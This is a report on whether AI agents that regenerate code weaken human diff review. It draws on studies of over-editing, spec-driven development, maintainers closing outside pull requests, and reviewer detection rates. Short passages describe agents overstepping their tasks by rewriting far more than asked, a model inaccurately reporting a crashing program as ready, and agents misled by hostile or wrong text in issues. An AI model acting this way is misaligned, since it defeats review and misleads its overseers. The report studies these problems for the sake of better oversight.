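# Whether Regenerated Code Undermines Human Review of AI-Written Software

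## What is a code diff, and what does regenerating code replace?

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Reviewers usually decide whether to accept the change by reading a diff, the list of lines added and removed, rather than the whole program. Teams rely on this step to find mistakes and to make it harder for anyone to slip in something harmful.

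An AI coding agent is a system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to finish a task. Instead of editing existing code, it can write the code again from scratch, using a description of what the program should do. The old and new versions may then have so little text in common that a diff is close to a printout of both. The question is whether people can still catch subtle errors and deliberate sabotage when that happens.

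### Versions, diffs and pull requests

A program's source code is text, usually in many files, and programmers keep it under version control. *About Version Control*, a chapter of the handbook for Git, the most widely used version control tool, defines version control as a system that records changes to files over time so that people can recall specific versions later. They can go back to an earlier version, compare two versions, or find out who introduced a problem and when. In Git, each saved version is a commit, which contains a snapshot of the project, the commit's author and date, and a pointer to the previous commit. To try something, programmers start a branch, which is a separate line of commits, and later merge it, which brings its changes into the main line.

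Git stores states, not changes, according to Git's glossary, so software has to compute a diff by comparing two snapshots. The usual method looks for the longest series of lines that occurs in both texts in the same order. It counts the remaining lines of the old text as removed and those of the new text as added. The method doesn't depend on what the code does. If a programmer moves a line, the diff shows one removal and one addition. If a programmer renames a variable throughout a file, every line containing it appears once as removed and once as added, although the program behaves exactly as before. Any two texts have a diff, but it isn't much use when the texts are unrelated.

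Most teams read diffs inside pull requests, which are proposals to merge one branch into another. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's code, describes the process in *About pull requests*. Colleagues comment on the diff line by line, the author responds with further changes, automated checks run, and somebody merges the branch once reviewers approve and the checks pass. The checks normally include the project's test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test suite covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

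### What a diff gives the reviewer

One benefit is that there is little to read. *Small CLs*, part of Google's public guide to code review, says that about 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large ("CL" is Google's term for a proposed change). Reviewers at Google may reject a change for its size alone. The guide also says to keep refactoring, which means restructuring code without altering what it does, in a separate change from bug fixes, because the two are much harder to follow when mixed.

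Reviewing a short diff works because the rest of the program is unchanged and has probably already been reviewed, tested and used to some extent. The reviewer has reason to trust that existing code and can focus on how the change affects it. A one-line change can still break distant code that depended on the old behaviour, but the reviewer knows where to start looking.

A diff is also part of the code's recorded history. Each commit has an author and usually a message giving the reason for it, and Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line. When a change would delete an odd-looking check, the reviewer can find out who added the check and why.

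### Regeneration and its degrees

Regeneration means writing code afresh from a description, tests and other records instead of editing the existing text. The programmer Chad Fowler makes the economic case for it in *Regenerative Software*, the December 2025 post that opened his blog on the idea, The Phoenix Architecture. Code used to be expensive to write, so people kept and repaired it. Once AI makes code cheap to write, Fowler argues, teams should replace it freely and focus on what outlasts it, mainly interfaces and tests.

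In the mildest form of regeneration, an agent asked to fix a bug rewrites half the function. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) call this over-editing in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They took 400 short, working Python functions, broke each one in one or two small places, and asked AI models to repair them. Because they had introduced the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest possible fix. In one function, only a single line was faulty. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and data conversions that the task did not call for. Its version and the one-line fix both passed all five tests.

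Zhu and colleagues gave the same broken function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, so the size of the rewrite depended more on the model than on the bug. Across the full set of functions, asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess editing by about a third, and the models fixed slightly more of the bugs. Some of this regeneration is therefore a bad default that users can correct with instructions.

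A maintainer, the person in charge of a project, may also use a contributor's idea without using their code. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw, described working this way in a January 2026 interview with the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Someone had submitted a pull request that added voice calling. According to a summary by the website Stellar Moments, Steinberger had a coding agent analyse the submission alongside the existing project and then reimplement the feature with a different design. Steinberger calls such contributions "prompt requests" because the maintainer wants the description, which an agent can act on. The project's existing code stays in place, and the agent's work can still arrive as an ordinary diff. But any reading or testing of the contributor's version applies to code that was never added to the project.

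The larger degrees of regeneration replace a whole module or a whole system. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes a 239-line module that a researcher deleted and had an AI model rebuild three times from written records. It also describes a company's 86 interlocking services, roughly half a million lines, which agents rewrote as one program in another language. Rebuilding a module leaves the surrounding code unchanged, so a reviewer can at least check how the new module connects to it, but a complete rewrite leaves no unchanged code to check against.

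### When the specification becomes the source

Rebuilding a module requires something to rebuild it from. Usually this is a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three tools for "spec-driven development" in September 2025 and found that the label covered quite different practices. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, separates three:

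- **Spec-first:** people write a careful specification before the agent starts and use it for the task at hand. Afterwards they may throw it away.
- **Spec-anchored:** people keep the specification after the task and update it as the feature changes. They may still edit the code as well.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and no human touches the code.

Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, builds a guide for practitioners on the same three levels.

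Spec-first and spec-anchored work can leave the diff's role in review largely unchanged. The agent reads the specification and writes a patch, which a person reviews. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* describes a spec-anchored method whose rule is to "fix the prompt first" and then update the code. According to the article, reviewers using this method can expect to spend less effort spotting bugs and more checking intent. Spec-as-source work makes regeneration the normal way to change a program. Of Böckeler's three tools, only Tessl was exploring this approach, and its generated files had a do-not-edit notice at the top.

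Vendors claim more than this. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* presents specifications as "directly generating working implementations". Böckeler nevertheless classed GitHub's tool as spec-first, because it opened a new branch for every specification and so seemed to tie the document to a single change. The tool also regenerated code when nobody wanted it to. Its agent mistook notes on the project's existing classes (units of code) for a new specification and wrote all the classes again, creating duplicates. These findings come from one engineer's trials of young products more than a year ago, and the products will have changed since.

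### The two kinds of change in symbols

Call the present program A0 and the next version A1. With a patch, the programmer starts from A0 and applies a diff d:

A0 → A1, where A1 = A0 + d

Everything outside d carries over, which is why a reviewer can get away with reading d. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, writes the alternative with a specification S and a generator G, here an AI agent:

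A0 = G(S0) and A1 = G(S1)

The person changes the specification from S0 to S1 and runs the generator again. The generator produces the new code, A1, without using the old code, A0, and Di Santi accepts that the two "may be structurally unrelated" even when each meets its own specification. Di Santi divides the specification into requirements, contracts (conditions that must always hold), interfaces, tests, and objectives such as speed, so it is broader than a paragraph of instructions.

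Generators of this sort are decades old. With GeneXus, a commercial platform that Di Santi takes as the main precedent, developers maintained a formal model of a business application and did not read the generated code. This was fairly safe because the generator followed fixed rules, so the same model always produced the same code. Language models don't guarantee this, and Böckeler got different code when running Tessl several times on one specification. G(S) therefore stands for one sample from many possible programs, and A1 can differ from A0 even if S1 and S0 are identical.

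A diff between the original code (A0) and the regenerated code (A1) mixes changes caused by the new requirement with incidental changes from regenerating the code, and nothing in the text shows which are which. This may be the most awkward part of regeneration for a reviewer.

Di Santi proposes checking each new program against the specification instead of comparing it with its predecessor. An outside validation process V does the checking, and the program is acceptable if V(A1, S1) = PASS. In a small trial, an agent used one fixed specification to write ten versions of a program that decides who may access what, in a low-level notation that few people read. All ten passed a common set of checks that included 1,000 randomized requests. Di Santi presents this as evidence that independently generated programs can agree on the cases tested, not as proof that they are correct. The approach can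 be no better than the specification and the validation process. If both omit a behaviour, a new program can lose it without failing any check.

### A worked example: five retries instead of three

Suppose a shop's software has a function that charges a customer for an order through a bank. If the bank does not approve the charge, the function retries up to three times.

```python
def pay(order):
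    max_retries = 3
    for attempt in range(1 + max_retries):
        if bank.already_charged(order):
            return "paid"
        if bank.charge(order) == "approved":
            return "paid"
    return "failed"
```

The fourth and fifth lines guard against charging a customer twice. Sometimes the bank charges the card but its reply gets lost. The function treats this as a failure and tries again. Before charging the card, these lines check whether the bank has already charged this order, and stop the function if it has. A programmer added them after a customer paid twice, but nobody wrote a test for them or included them in the specification.

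The test suite has three tests, which use a stand-in for the bank that always replies. If the bank approves at once, the function must return "paid" after one request. If it refuses twice and then approves, the function must return "paid" after three. If it always refuses, the function must return "failed" after four requests under the old rule and six under the new one.

Now the shop wants five retries. Apart from the new number in the third test, the patch is one line:

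```diff
 def pay(order):
-    max_retries = 3
+    max_retries = 5
     for attempt in range(1 + max_retries):
         if bank.already_charged(order):
             return "paid"
```

The minus sign marks the removed line, and the plus sign marks the added one. The other lines are unchanged context, which diff tools print to show where the change is. A reviewer can read the diff in a few seconds and see that the guard is still in place.

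Alternatively, someone changes "three" to "five" in the specification and an agent writes the function again:

```python
def pay(order):
    retries_left = 5
    reply = bank.charge(order)
    while reply != "approved" and retries_left > 0:
        reply = bank.charge(order)
        retries_left = retries_left - 1
    if reply == "approved":
        return "paid"
    return "failed"
```

This code is decent and passes all three tests, but it no longer has the guard. When a reply goes missing, the function charges the card again. If every reply goes missing and the bank treats each request as new, the customer pays six times for one order. Treude describes a very similar case, in which the code lost a retry safeguard that programmers had added after a failure and never documented.

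The guard had entered A0 as a patch and was not in S0, so A0 was no longer exactly G(S0), and nothing in S1 required the regenerated code to include the guard. The Phoenix Architecture's *The Phoenix Primitives* (2026) also uses a payment module as its example. Fowler argues there that a team can delete such a module and regenerate it from its specification, its evaluations (tests that any version must pass), its agreed boundary with neighbouring services, and a record of what produced each version. This works for the shop's function only if someone has first written the rule against double charging into one of those four.

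Fowler also writes that a diff between two generated versions "tells you almost nothing" about what changed in behaviour or intent. That goes a little too far for this case. The diff of the two functions removes six lines, including the guard, and adds seven, leaving only the first and last lines unchanged. A careful reader of nine lines of code might well notice the missing guard and ask where it went. Reviewers of the one-line patch didn't have to check for this, because the patch didn't touch the guard. In the regenerated version, the guard's removal looks just like the harmless removal of the old loop, and the reviewer has to work out which removal is harmless. A module of a thousand lines could hold dozens of such guards.

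## Who regenerates code instead of merging changes, and why?

Maintainers of several well-known open-source projects now turn away code from outsiders and have their own AI agents write the changes. In the best-documented cases, a person still reads the agent's diff before merging it. Fewer developers merge code that nobody has read, and hardly anyone has described routinely regenerating a program from its specification. These practices differ greatly in how much they leave for human reviewers to do, though people often discuss them all as the end of the pull request.

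### Prompt requests

In the January 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, which Versolexis published as an automatic transcript, Peter Steinberger said he rewrites every incoming pull request, not only the one for voice calling. He values contributors' prompts more than their code because the prompts show how they reached the solution. Someone who wants a feature can skip the code and write a detailed issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) for his agent to work from.

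Steinberger doesn't want contributors to submit small fixes as code. Steinberger estimates that reviewing one takes ten times as long as typing "fix" into an agent and waiting a few minutes. The estimate leaves out the time to review the agent's fix, but Steinberger often skips that review. It's also unclear how much of a typical contribution survives the rewriting. Steinberger recalled merging about 500 pull requests, and some may have kept much of the original code.

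*From Pull Requests to Prompt Requests* (Revilla, 2026) makes a similar proposal for jPOS, a payments project Revilla founded, which large companies use to handle billions of dollars a day. A prompt request would include the problem, its context in the project, the likely side effects, the prompt, and the expected outcome with tests. The maintainer could then refine the prompt, try it on different models, and generate the final code. Revilla would still inspect the diffs the agent produces, so the proposal changes who writes the code but keeps human review.

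### Projects that closed to outside code

tldraw, a toolkit for building drawing apps, began closing outsiders' pull requests automatically in January 2026. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, explains the decision as tldraw's founder. Many of the pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and the team had started merging some. Then Ruiz noticed that their authors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes halfway, and had sent dozens of pull requests to other projects.

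Some of the strangest fixes began with Ruiz's own AI script, which turned hasty notes about bugs into full issues. When a note was too vague, the script sometimes produced an imaginary bug or a useless solution, written up as neatly as a careful report. Outsiders gave these issues to their own agents without anyone checking whether they made sense, and the agents wrote fixes for problems that did not exist.

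Ruiz does not object to AI-written code, which tldraw's own team also produces, but argues that code from strangers is no longer worth much. If anyone can generate code and reviewers can hardly tell good work from bad, the value of outside contributions is, in Ruiz's view, "probably less than zero".

The newsletter Latent Space reports that Flue, a framework for building AI agents, automatically closes every outside pull request. Bug reports and proposed fixes become issues, and feature requests become discussions. Once the team has decided what to do, its agents handle the research, design, implementation and "initial review". The team can therefore consider a contributor's idea without having to review their diff.

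GitHub made such policies easier to enforce on 13 February 2026. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that a project can turn off pull requests entirely or let only collaborators, meaning people with permission to change its code, open them. GitHub recommended turning them off for read-only copies of projects and for code that people share without wanting contributions. It did not mention regeneration. Existing pull requests and their review discussions stay visible if a project restricts pull requests to collaborators, but are hidden if it turns them off.

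In June GitHub added a way to limit how many pull requests outsiders can have open, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). Later that month, GitHub extended the controls to issues by letting projects allow only collaborators to create them, according to its post *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026). A project that uses this restriction also prevents outsiders from submitting prompt requests as issues.

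Closures are fairly common among prominent projects, although no source here counts them systematically. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) collects several from the first half of 2026. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, accepts pull requests by invitation only. The terminal program Ghostty requires an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. Ladybird, a web browser engine, stopped accepting public pull requests in June. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, expects large open-source projects to eventually close contributions completely.

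However, a project closed to outside contributions does not necessarily regenerate them. Ladybird's founder wanted fewer people responsible for code that handles untrusted input from the whole internet. The note-taking app Joplin closes newcomers' pull requests because it lacks people to review them, according to its *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. Counting closures would therefore overstate how many maintainers replace outside code with their own agents' versions.

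### Vercel's agents and the person who merges

The fullest account of agents writing the changes comes from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. It maintains AI SDK, an open-source library with more than 20 million weekly downloads that programmers use to build AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the chain of agents that Vercel built in response, each with one job.

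On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from AI web searches. One agent classified the request as a feature. Another wrote a small test program to confirm the feature was missing, then wrote a specification. A third implemented the specification and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked. A review agent rated the risks as low and approved the change. Lars Grammel then read the agents' evidence, reviewed the code and merged it.

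This was ordinary patching, even though a specification came first. The agents wrote the specification for a single task and added to existing code, which makes it spec-first work in Böckeler's terms. They also still used the diff for review. In a course on building such systems, Vercel has the checking agent examine the diff instead of relying on the confidence of the agent that wrote it. People review riskier changes more closely, giving documentation fixes a quick look and changes to the library's public interface a deep review.

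Four weeks after the launch, the agents were writing between 25 and 35% of the pull requests that the project merged each week. Grammel and Dodds also write that the system "closes 70-80% of issues". Their more detailed figure is that the agents closed over 75% of the issues closed in July, not 75% of all open issues. The backlog fell by about 17%, from 1,022 issues to 844, by early August. Vercel sells the infrastructure that these agents run on, so it has an interest in presenting the results well. Grammel and Dodds also don't report how many faults got past the human reviewer, which matters more for judging review.

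### Why maintainers prefer their own agents

In April, Latent Space (2026) gave three reasons for preferring prompts to pull requests. Prompts don't cause merge conflicts, maintainers can correct them more easily than code, and contributors have less chance to slip something malicious into an innocent-looking change. Grammel adds that maintainers can come to trust their own agents.

A merge conflict arises when two branches change the same lines and Git cannot tell which version to keep. Conflicts become more likely the longer a pull request waits, so a backlog of 800 is a problem. A prompt contains no lines of code to conflict with, and an agent can apply it to the current version. But agents can also repair conflicts. When Vercel's agents copied the website-blocking feature into an older version of AI SDK, the change conflicted with the existing code, and the agent responsible pushed a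 fix 17 minutes later. If agents can do that reliably, avoiding conflicts is a weak reason to discard a good contribution.

The argument about correction is stronger. Revilla considers it ten times harder to analyse a stranger's AI-written pull request than to explore the same idea with one's own agent. A maintainer who does the prompting can question the plan, ask about side effects, and request tests wherever a similar change has gone wrong before, instead of having to guess from the finished code what the contributor asked for and why the agent chose this solution. Nobody appears to have measured the difference, but once or twice, while cleaning up a stranger's pull request, Ruiz thought it would have been easier to generate the change from scratch.

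This works only if the maintainer can spot a bad request. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher (2026) reports that many users of Pi, an open-source coding agent, have an AI model rewrite their bug reports, which then contain confident but wrong explanations of the cause. When Ronacher gives such a report to an agent, it tends to follow the wrong explanation despite instructions not to trust any analysis in the report. He would rather receive only what the user did, what they expected, what happened, and the exact error message, which is much less than the detailed plan Revilla invites.

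Grammel argues that a team can spend less time reviewing fixes from its own agent once it has reason to trust them. If the team uses the same agent with the same instructions to fix many bugs of one kind, it learns how often the results are good. It has no such record for a stranger's agent. The argument seems reasonable for routine fixes, but a good record on one kind of bug is weak evidence about an unusual change, and a new model could alter the agent's behaviour.

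Discarding outside code also removes one obvious way to attack a project, but the remaining text can still influence what an agent writes. Grammel and Dodds therefore treat every issue, comment and link as potentially hostile. They isolate each agent, give it only the passwords and keys it needs, and rely on human review as the final safeguard. An agent that reimplements a malicious contribution may also reproduce the harmful part.

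### What maintainers lose with the contributor's code

Ronacher disagrees with Steinberger about the value of code that nobody will merge. "I actually value seeing a terrible implementation of something," Ronacher said in an April 2026 podcast, according to the notes in *Prompt Request over Pull Request*. Even a bad implementation shows what the contributor wanted and saves the maintainer the time of trying the idea out. Mario Zechner, who created Pi, similarly thinks that once he understands what a pull request is supposed to do, starting again is probably faster than fixing it.

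All three are willing to discard the code but disagree about what best conveys the contributor's intention. Ronacher's point matters most for details the contributor didn't think to mention. Suppose someone had written the shop's payment function after seeing a customer get charged twice. Their code would include a guard against double charging, but their prompt might only ask for automatic retries. A maintainer who read the code could notice the guard and ask about it.

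tldraw's policy leaves room for this. tldraw's *Contributing* page rules out code contributions but invites people to link to a branch from an issue if a code example would help. Some of Codex's users do much the same, Shigeoka reports, by attaching a working example to a feature request. Pi still merges a little outside code as well. It automatically closes pull requests from people the maintainers have not approved, but over 90 days the project eventually merged 60 of 714, or about 8%.

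Maintainers can also keep the contributor's code and finish it themselves. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang recommends this when the idea is sound and only mechanical corrections remain. The maintainer takes over the pull request, has an agent make the corrections, and merges the result. After the takeover, the contributor can no longer change the pull request, so they can't add anything after the maintainer has looked. Taking over avoids the delay of sending comments back and forth, and the contributor's code and the agent's corrections still go through review.

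Fred Schott, who created Flue and the web framework Astro, worries about who will maintain projects. Maintainers have traditionally used pull requests to teach newcomers and to learn whom they could trust with more responsibility. Schott told Latent Space that if a project keeps narrowing, it is unclear what happens when its few maintainers go on vacation. Joplin accepts code only from long-term contributors, so while that policy lasts, newcomers can't become long-term contributors by sending code. Latent Space suggests that people could earn trust through issues and discussions. Taking part in those might show good judgement, but it gives newcomers less practice with the code.

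The loss would eventually affect review, because a reviewer can recognise a missing safeguard more easily if they know why someone added it. In a July 2026 essay quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Ronacher argues that much of this knowledge spreads through slow work such as reading a colleague's code and asking questions about it. Ronacher accepts that some of that slowness was waste, but argues that some of it helped people maintain a shared understanding of the system. A maintainer who asks only their own agent for changes has fewer chances to pass on that understanding.

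### Unread code and programs rebuilt from specifications

Steinberger discards other people's code and also releases code without reading it, which may be why people confuse the two habits. On the day of the interview, Steinberger was working on a 15,000-line change that moved OpenClaw to a plugin design, and had not read all of it. Steinberger considers most code "boring plumbing" that moves data from one place to another, and concentrates on the structure, watches the code as the agent writes it, and has the agent run the tests before merging.

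Ronacher describes OpenClaw and the JavaScript toolkit Bun as already doing "fully detached, automated software engineering", and says Pi is far from that point. Another product, Spawn, appears to have gone at least as far. Willison quotes its developers as saying their agents change the live code directly and release new versions hourly, which leaves little time for anyone to read the changes. These are developers' descriptions of their own projects, and they don't establish how widespread the practice is. Vercel's developers automate a great deal, but they chose to have a person review every change because so many applications depend on their software.

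Routinely rebuilding a program from its specification is another practice, and Steinberger's interview offers little support for it. In spring 2025, Steinberger had one AI model reduce an existing project to a 400-line specification and another build the program from it. The second model's output described the program as ready for use, but the program crashed on launch. After the agent worked on it for several more hours, the program had a login page and partly worked. Models have improved greatly since then, but Steinberger also objects to spending hours on a specification and then leaving a machine to build from it all day, because people discover what they want while trying things out.

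Most of the other published cases are trials, such as Treude's rebuilt module and Böckeler's runs of Tessl, or one-off migrations. A company that moves a large program to a new language, as Bun's developers did, regenerates the code once and then goes back to editing it. Vercel, tldraw, Flue and jPOS have not described deleting working code and regenerating it whenever a requirement changes.

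## How many defects do people catch when they review a diff?

When researchers plant a fault in a short diff, reviewers find it about half the time, but the rate depends heavily on the fault. In one experiment, two thirds of reviewers spotted a well-known type of security flaw, while only a fifth spotted a less familiar one in nearly the same code. These rates are the baseline for measuring any harm that regeneration does to review.

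Only two of the experiments below measured how many defects people caught in diffs. In the others, people reviewed whole programs or code that an AI agent had just written. Those results apply less directly to diffs, but the tasks are closer to what a reviewer faces after code is regenerated.

### Security flaws in a small change

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had worked as professional developers for at least three years. Each participant reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations, with the old and new code side by side. The researchers did not mention security beforehand.

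Both versions of the change had a flaw caused by failing to check input. In the version that 80 participants saw, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, so an attacker could type text that altered the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and a well-known web comic. The other 66 participants saw a version that accepted a quantity without checking that it was within limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. Unlike SQL injection, this flaw has no famous attack that might remind a reviewer to look for it.

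SQL injection was much easier to spot than the unchecked quantity. It was found by 52 of 80 participants (65%), compared with 14 of 66 (21%) for the unchecked quantity, though the article's text gives the latter as 18%. Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentage of participants who found it was about three times as high.

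The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Sixty people, 41% of the total, never found the flaw in their version. Many of those who succeeded the second time said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

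Braz and colleagues had no comparison group that looked again without a warning, so rereading the code may account for some of the improvement. It probably doesn't account for much, because the change also contained an ordinary logic bug that 76 participants found on the first reading and no one else found on the second. The warning seems to have directed people's attention to security without making them more careful in general. It also did little for people who didn't recognise the flaw. Eight of those who never found the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the logic bug for the vulnerability.

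Reviewers outside experiments may also need a reminder to consider security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most developers did not immediately mention security as a focus of their reviews.

Reviewers also miss vulnerabilities when they are asked to look for them from the start. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were SQL injection, cross-site scripting (running code in another user's browser) and cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending an unwanted request). Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored well partly because they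 were more willing to flag code.

Braz and colleagues cite that experiment as a sign of relatively low effectiveness, but they also cite evidence that review helps. A study of more than 3,000 open-source projects by Thompson and Wagner concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when reviewers miss a large share of flaws. Several studies found that extra reviews and reviewers help, but a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, contradicted them.

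### The position of a fault in the diff

Reviewers don't pay equal attention to every part of a diff. Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested this with 106 participants, 72 of whom were software developers. They planted two unrelated bugs in different files of one Java change and randomly varied which file came first and which came last.

One bug was in a discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 participants found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The other bug was a missing "break" statement that doubled the shipping cost for UK customers. When its file came first, 26 of 50 participants found the bug, compared with 24 of 56 when it came last. Chance could easily explain that second difference, so the evidence for an effect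 of position comes from the discount bug alone.

Most participants said afterwards that position had made no difference. Reviewers who don't notice their attention fading are unlikely to compensate for it. 26 people found both bugs and 30 found neither, even though the bugs were ordinary ones that require no security knowledge to find.

Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files that appeared later in a pull request received fewer review comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines. This fits the result for the discount bug, although the later files may have had fewer problems.

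### What reviewers hope to find and what they comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied everyday review at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers surveyed, 44% said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. The researchers also sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject. Only 78 (14%) were about defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% were about improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts.

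Five of the 570 comments (just under 1%) concerned security. The proportion was about the same in a separate study of Chromium that Braz and colleagues cite.

These percentages are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. Few comments about defects could mean that there were few to find. The sample also left out discussions with fewer than two comments. But the interviews suggest that reviewers miss defects. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem. Others said that some reviewers look only for easy errors.

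Bacchelli and Bird think the main obstacle to finding defects is understanding the change. Programmers said that finding them required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback. They generally described that feedback as deeper and more likely to uncover subtle defects.

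This is opinion, not a measurement of what reviewers who know the code catch, but it affects how to interpret the experiments. Braz and colleagues wrote new code so that no reviewer would have the advantage of already knowing it. A maintainer who remembers why their project's safeguards are there might do considerably better. Regenerating the code could remove part of that advantage, because the maintainer would still know the program's purpose and history but not the new code.

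### Silent defects in an agent's code

The newest experiment on AI-written code, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each. For each task, an agent wrote a function directly into a file, and the participant decided whether it was ready to hand over. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions, but they had no diff to review.

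The agent's code was correct in two of each participant's six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before finishing, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), yet their average confidence that their solution met all the requirements was 4.13 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the code is correct.

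Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the fault when the checks failed visibly, but they give no percentage. They also don't report separate confidence ratings for visible failures or correct code, or how often people suspected a fault in correct code. Without that last figure, it's hard to tell whether those who found more defects were better at separating good code from bad or just more suspicious. Edmundson's results have the same problem.

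Results also varied widely between tasks around the 39% average. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In a scheduling task, code meant to merge overlapping class times also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that. Six different defects could have produced a very different average.

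Participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain most of the failures. In 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35 tasks, participants ran a test or otherwise produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. More tasks failed because participants never examined the right case than because they misread the evidence. For example, a participant could expose the billing defect by testing a charge together with an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero.

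Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of that improvement may come from practice, but it resembles the effect of the warning in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

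A visible failure may have a similar effect, though perhaps a brief one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, the effect would rarely help reviewers of a good agent, who would see long runs of correct work between faults.

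In a larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) followed 917 students as they repaired faulty AI-written code. The students knew from the start that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and they could see which tests failed, so the study concerns how people repair faults once they know something is wrong and does not measure detection.

### Automation bias and AI-written review comments

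Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It matters for review because many teams now have an AI model comment on code before a person reads it.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 people, all but one of them professional developers, review Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted 48 issues in total. Most of these were maintenance problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. About a fifth of the Java issues and a third of the Python issues affected how the program worked.

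Reviewers who started from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started from a review by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, also found 50%, even though that review already contained 42% of the issues on average. They kept most of the AI's comments and found hardly any of the planted issues it had missed.

Reviewers who were given AI comments listed more problems in their final reviews, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 for reviewers working alone. The extra problems were mostly minor, and detection of severe issues did not improve. The AI review also narrowed where people looked. Reviewers with AI comments covered 371 different lines in total, while those working alone commented on 484. The AI review did not save any measurable time.

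The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so its estimate is imprecise. An AI review could have halved the odds of finding a planted issue or doubled them. The results show no sign of a benefit for severe faults, but they don't rule one out. Participants read whole programs, so the results don't show how AI comments affect attention to a diff.

In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues wrote a review that pointed out every planted issue and presented it as the work of an AI. Reviewers usually kept all of its comments and so reported every issue. This suggests that people largely follow an AI review whether it is good or mediocre. Today's models are much better at finding bugs than GPT-4, so their comments should help reviewers catch more faults. But reviewers may catch little of what the model misses. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before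 looking at the AI's comments.

Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants started a code review with or without comments already in place. The comments helped reviewers find specific types of bugs that they might otherwise have overlooked.

Evidence on newer AI reviewers is growing, but it mostly concerns what the models find on their own. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents CRBugBench, which tests whether AI review agents can find real bugs in the pull requests that introduced them, including some that human reviewers missed. A high score would show that agents can find such bugs, but not whether people still look for problems the agents didn't flag.

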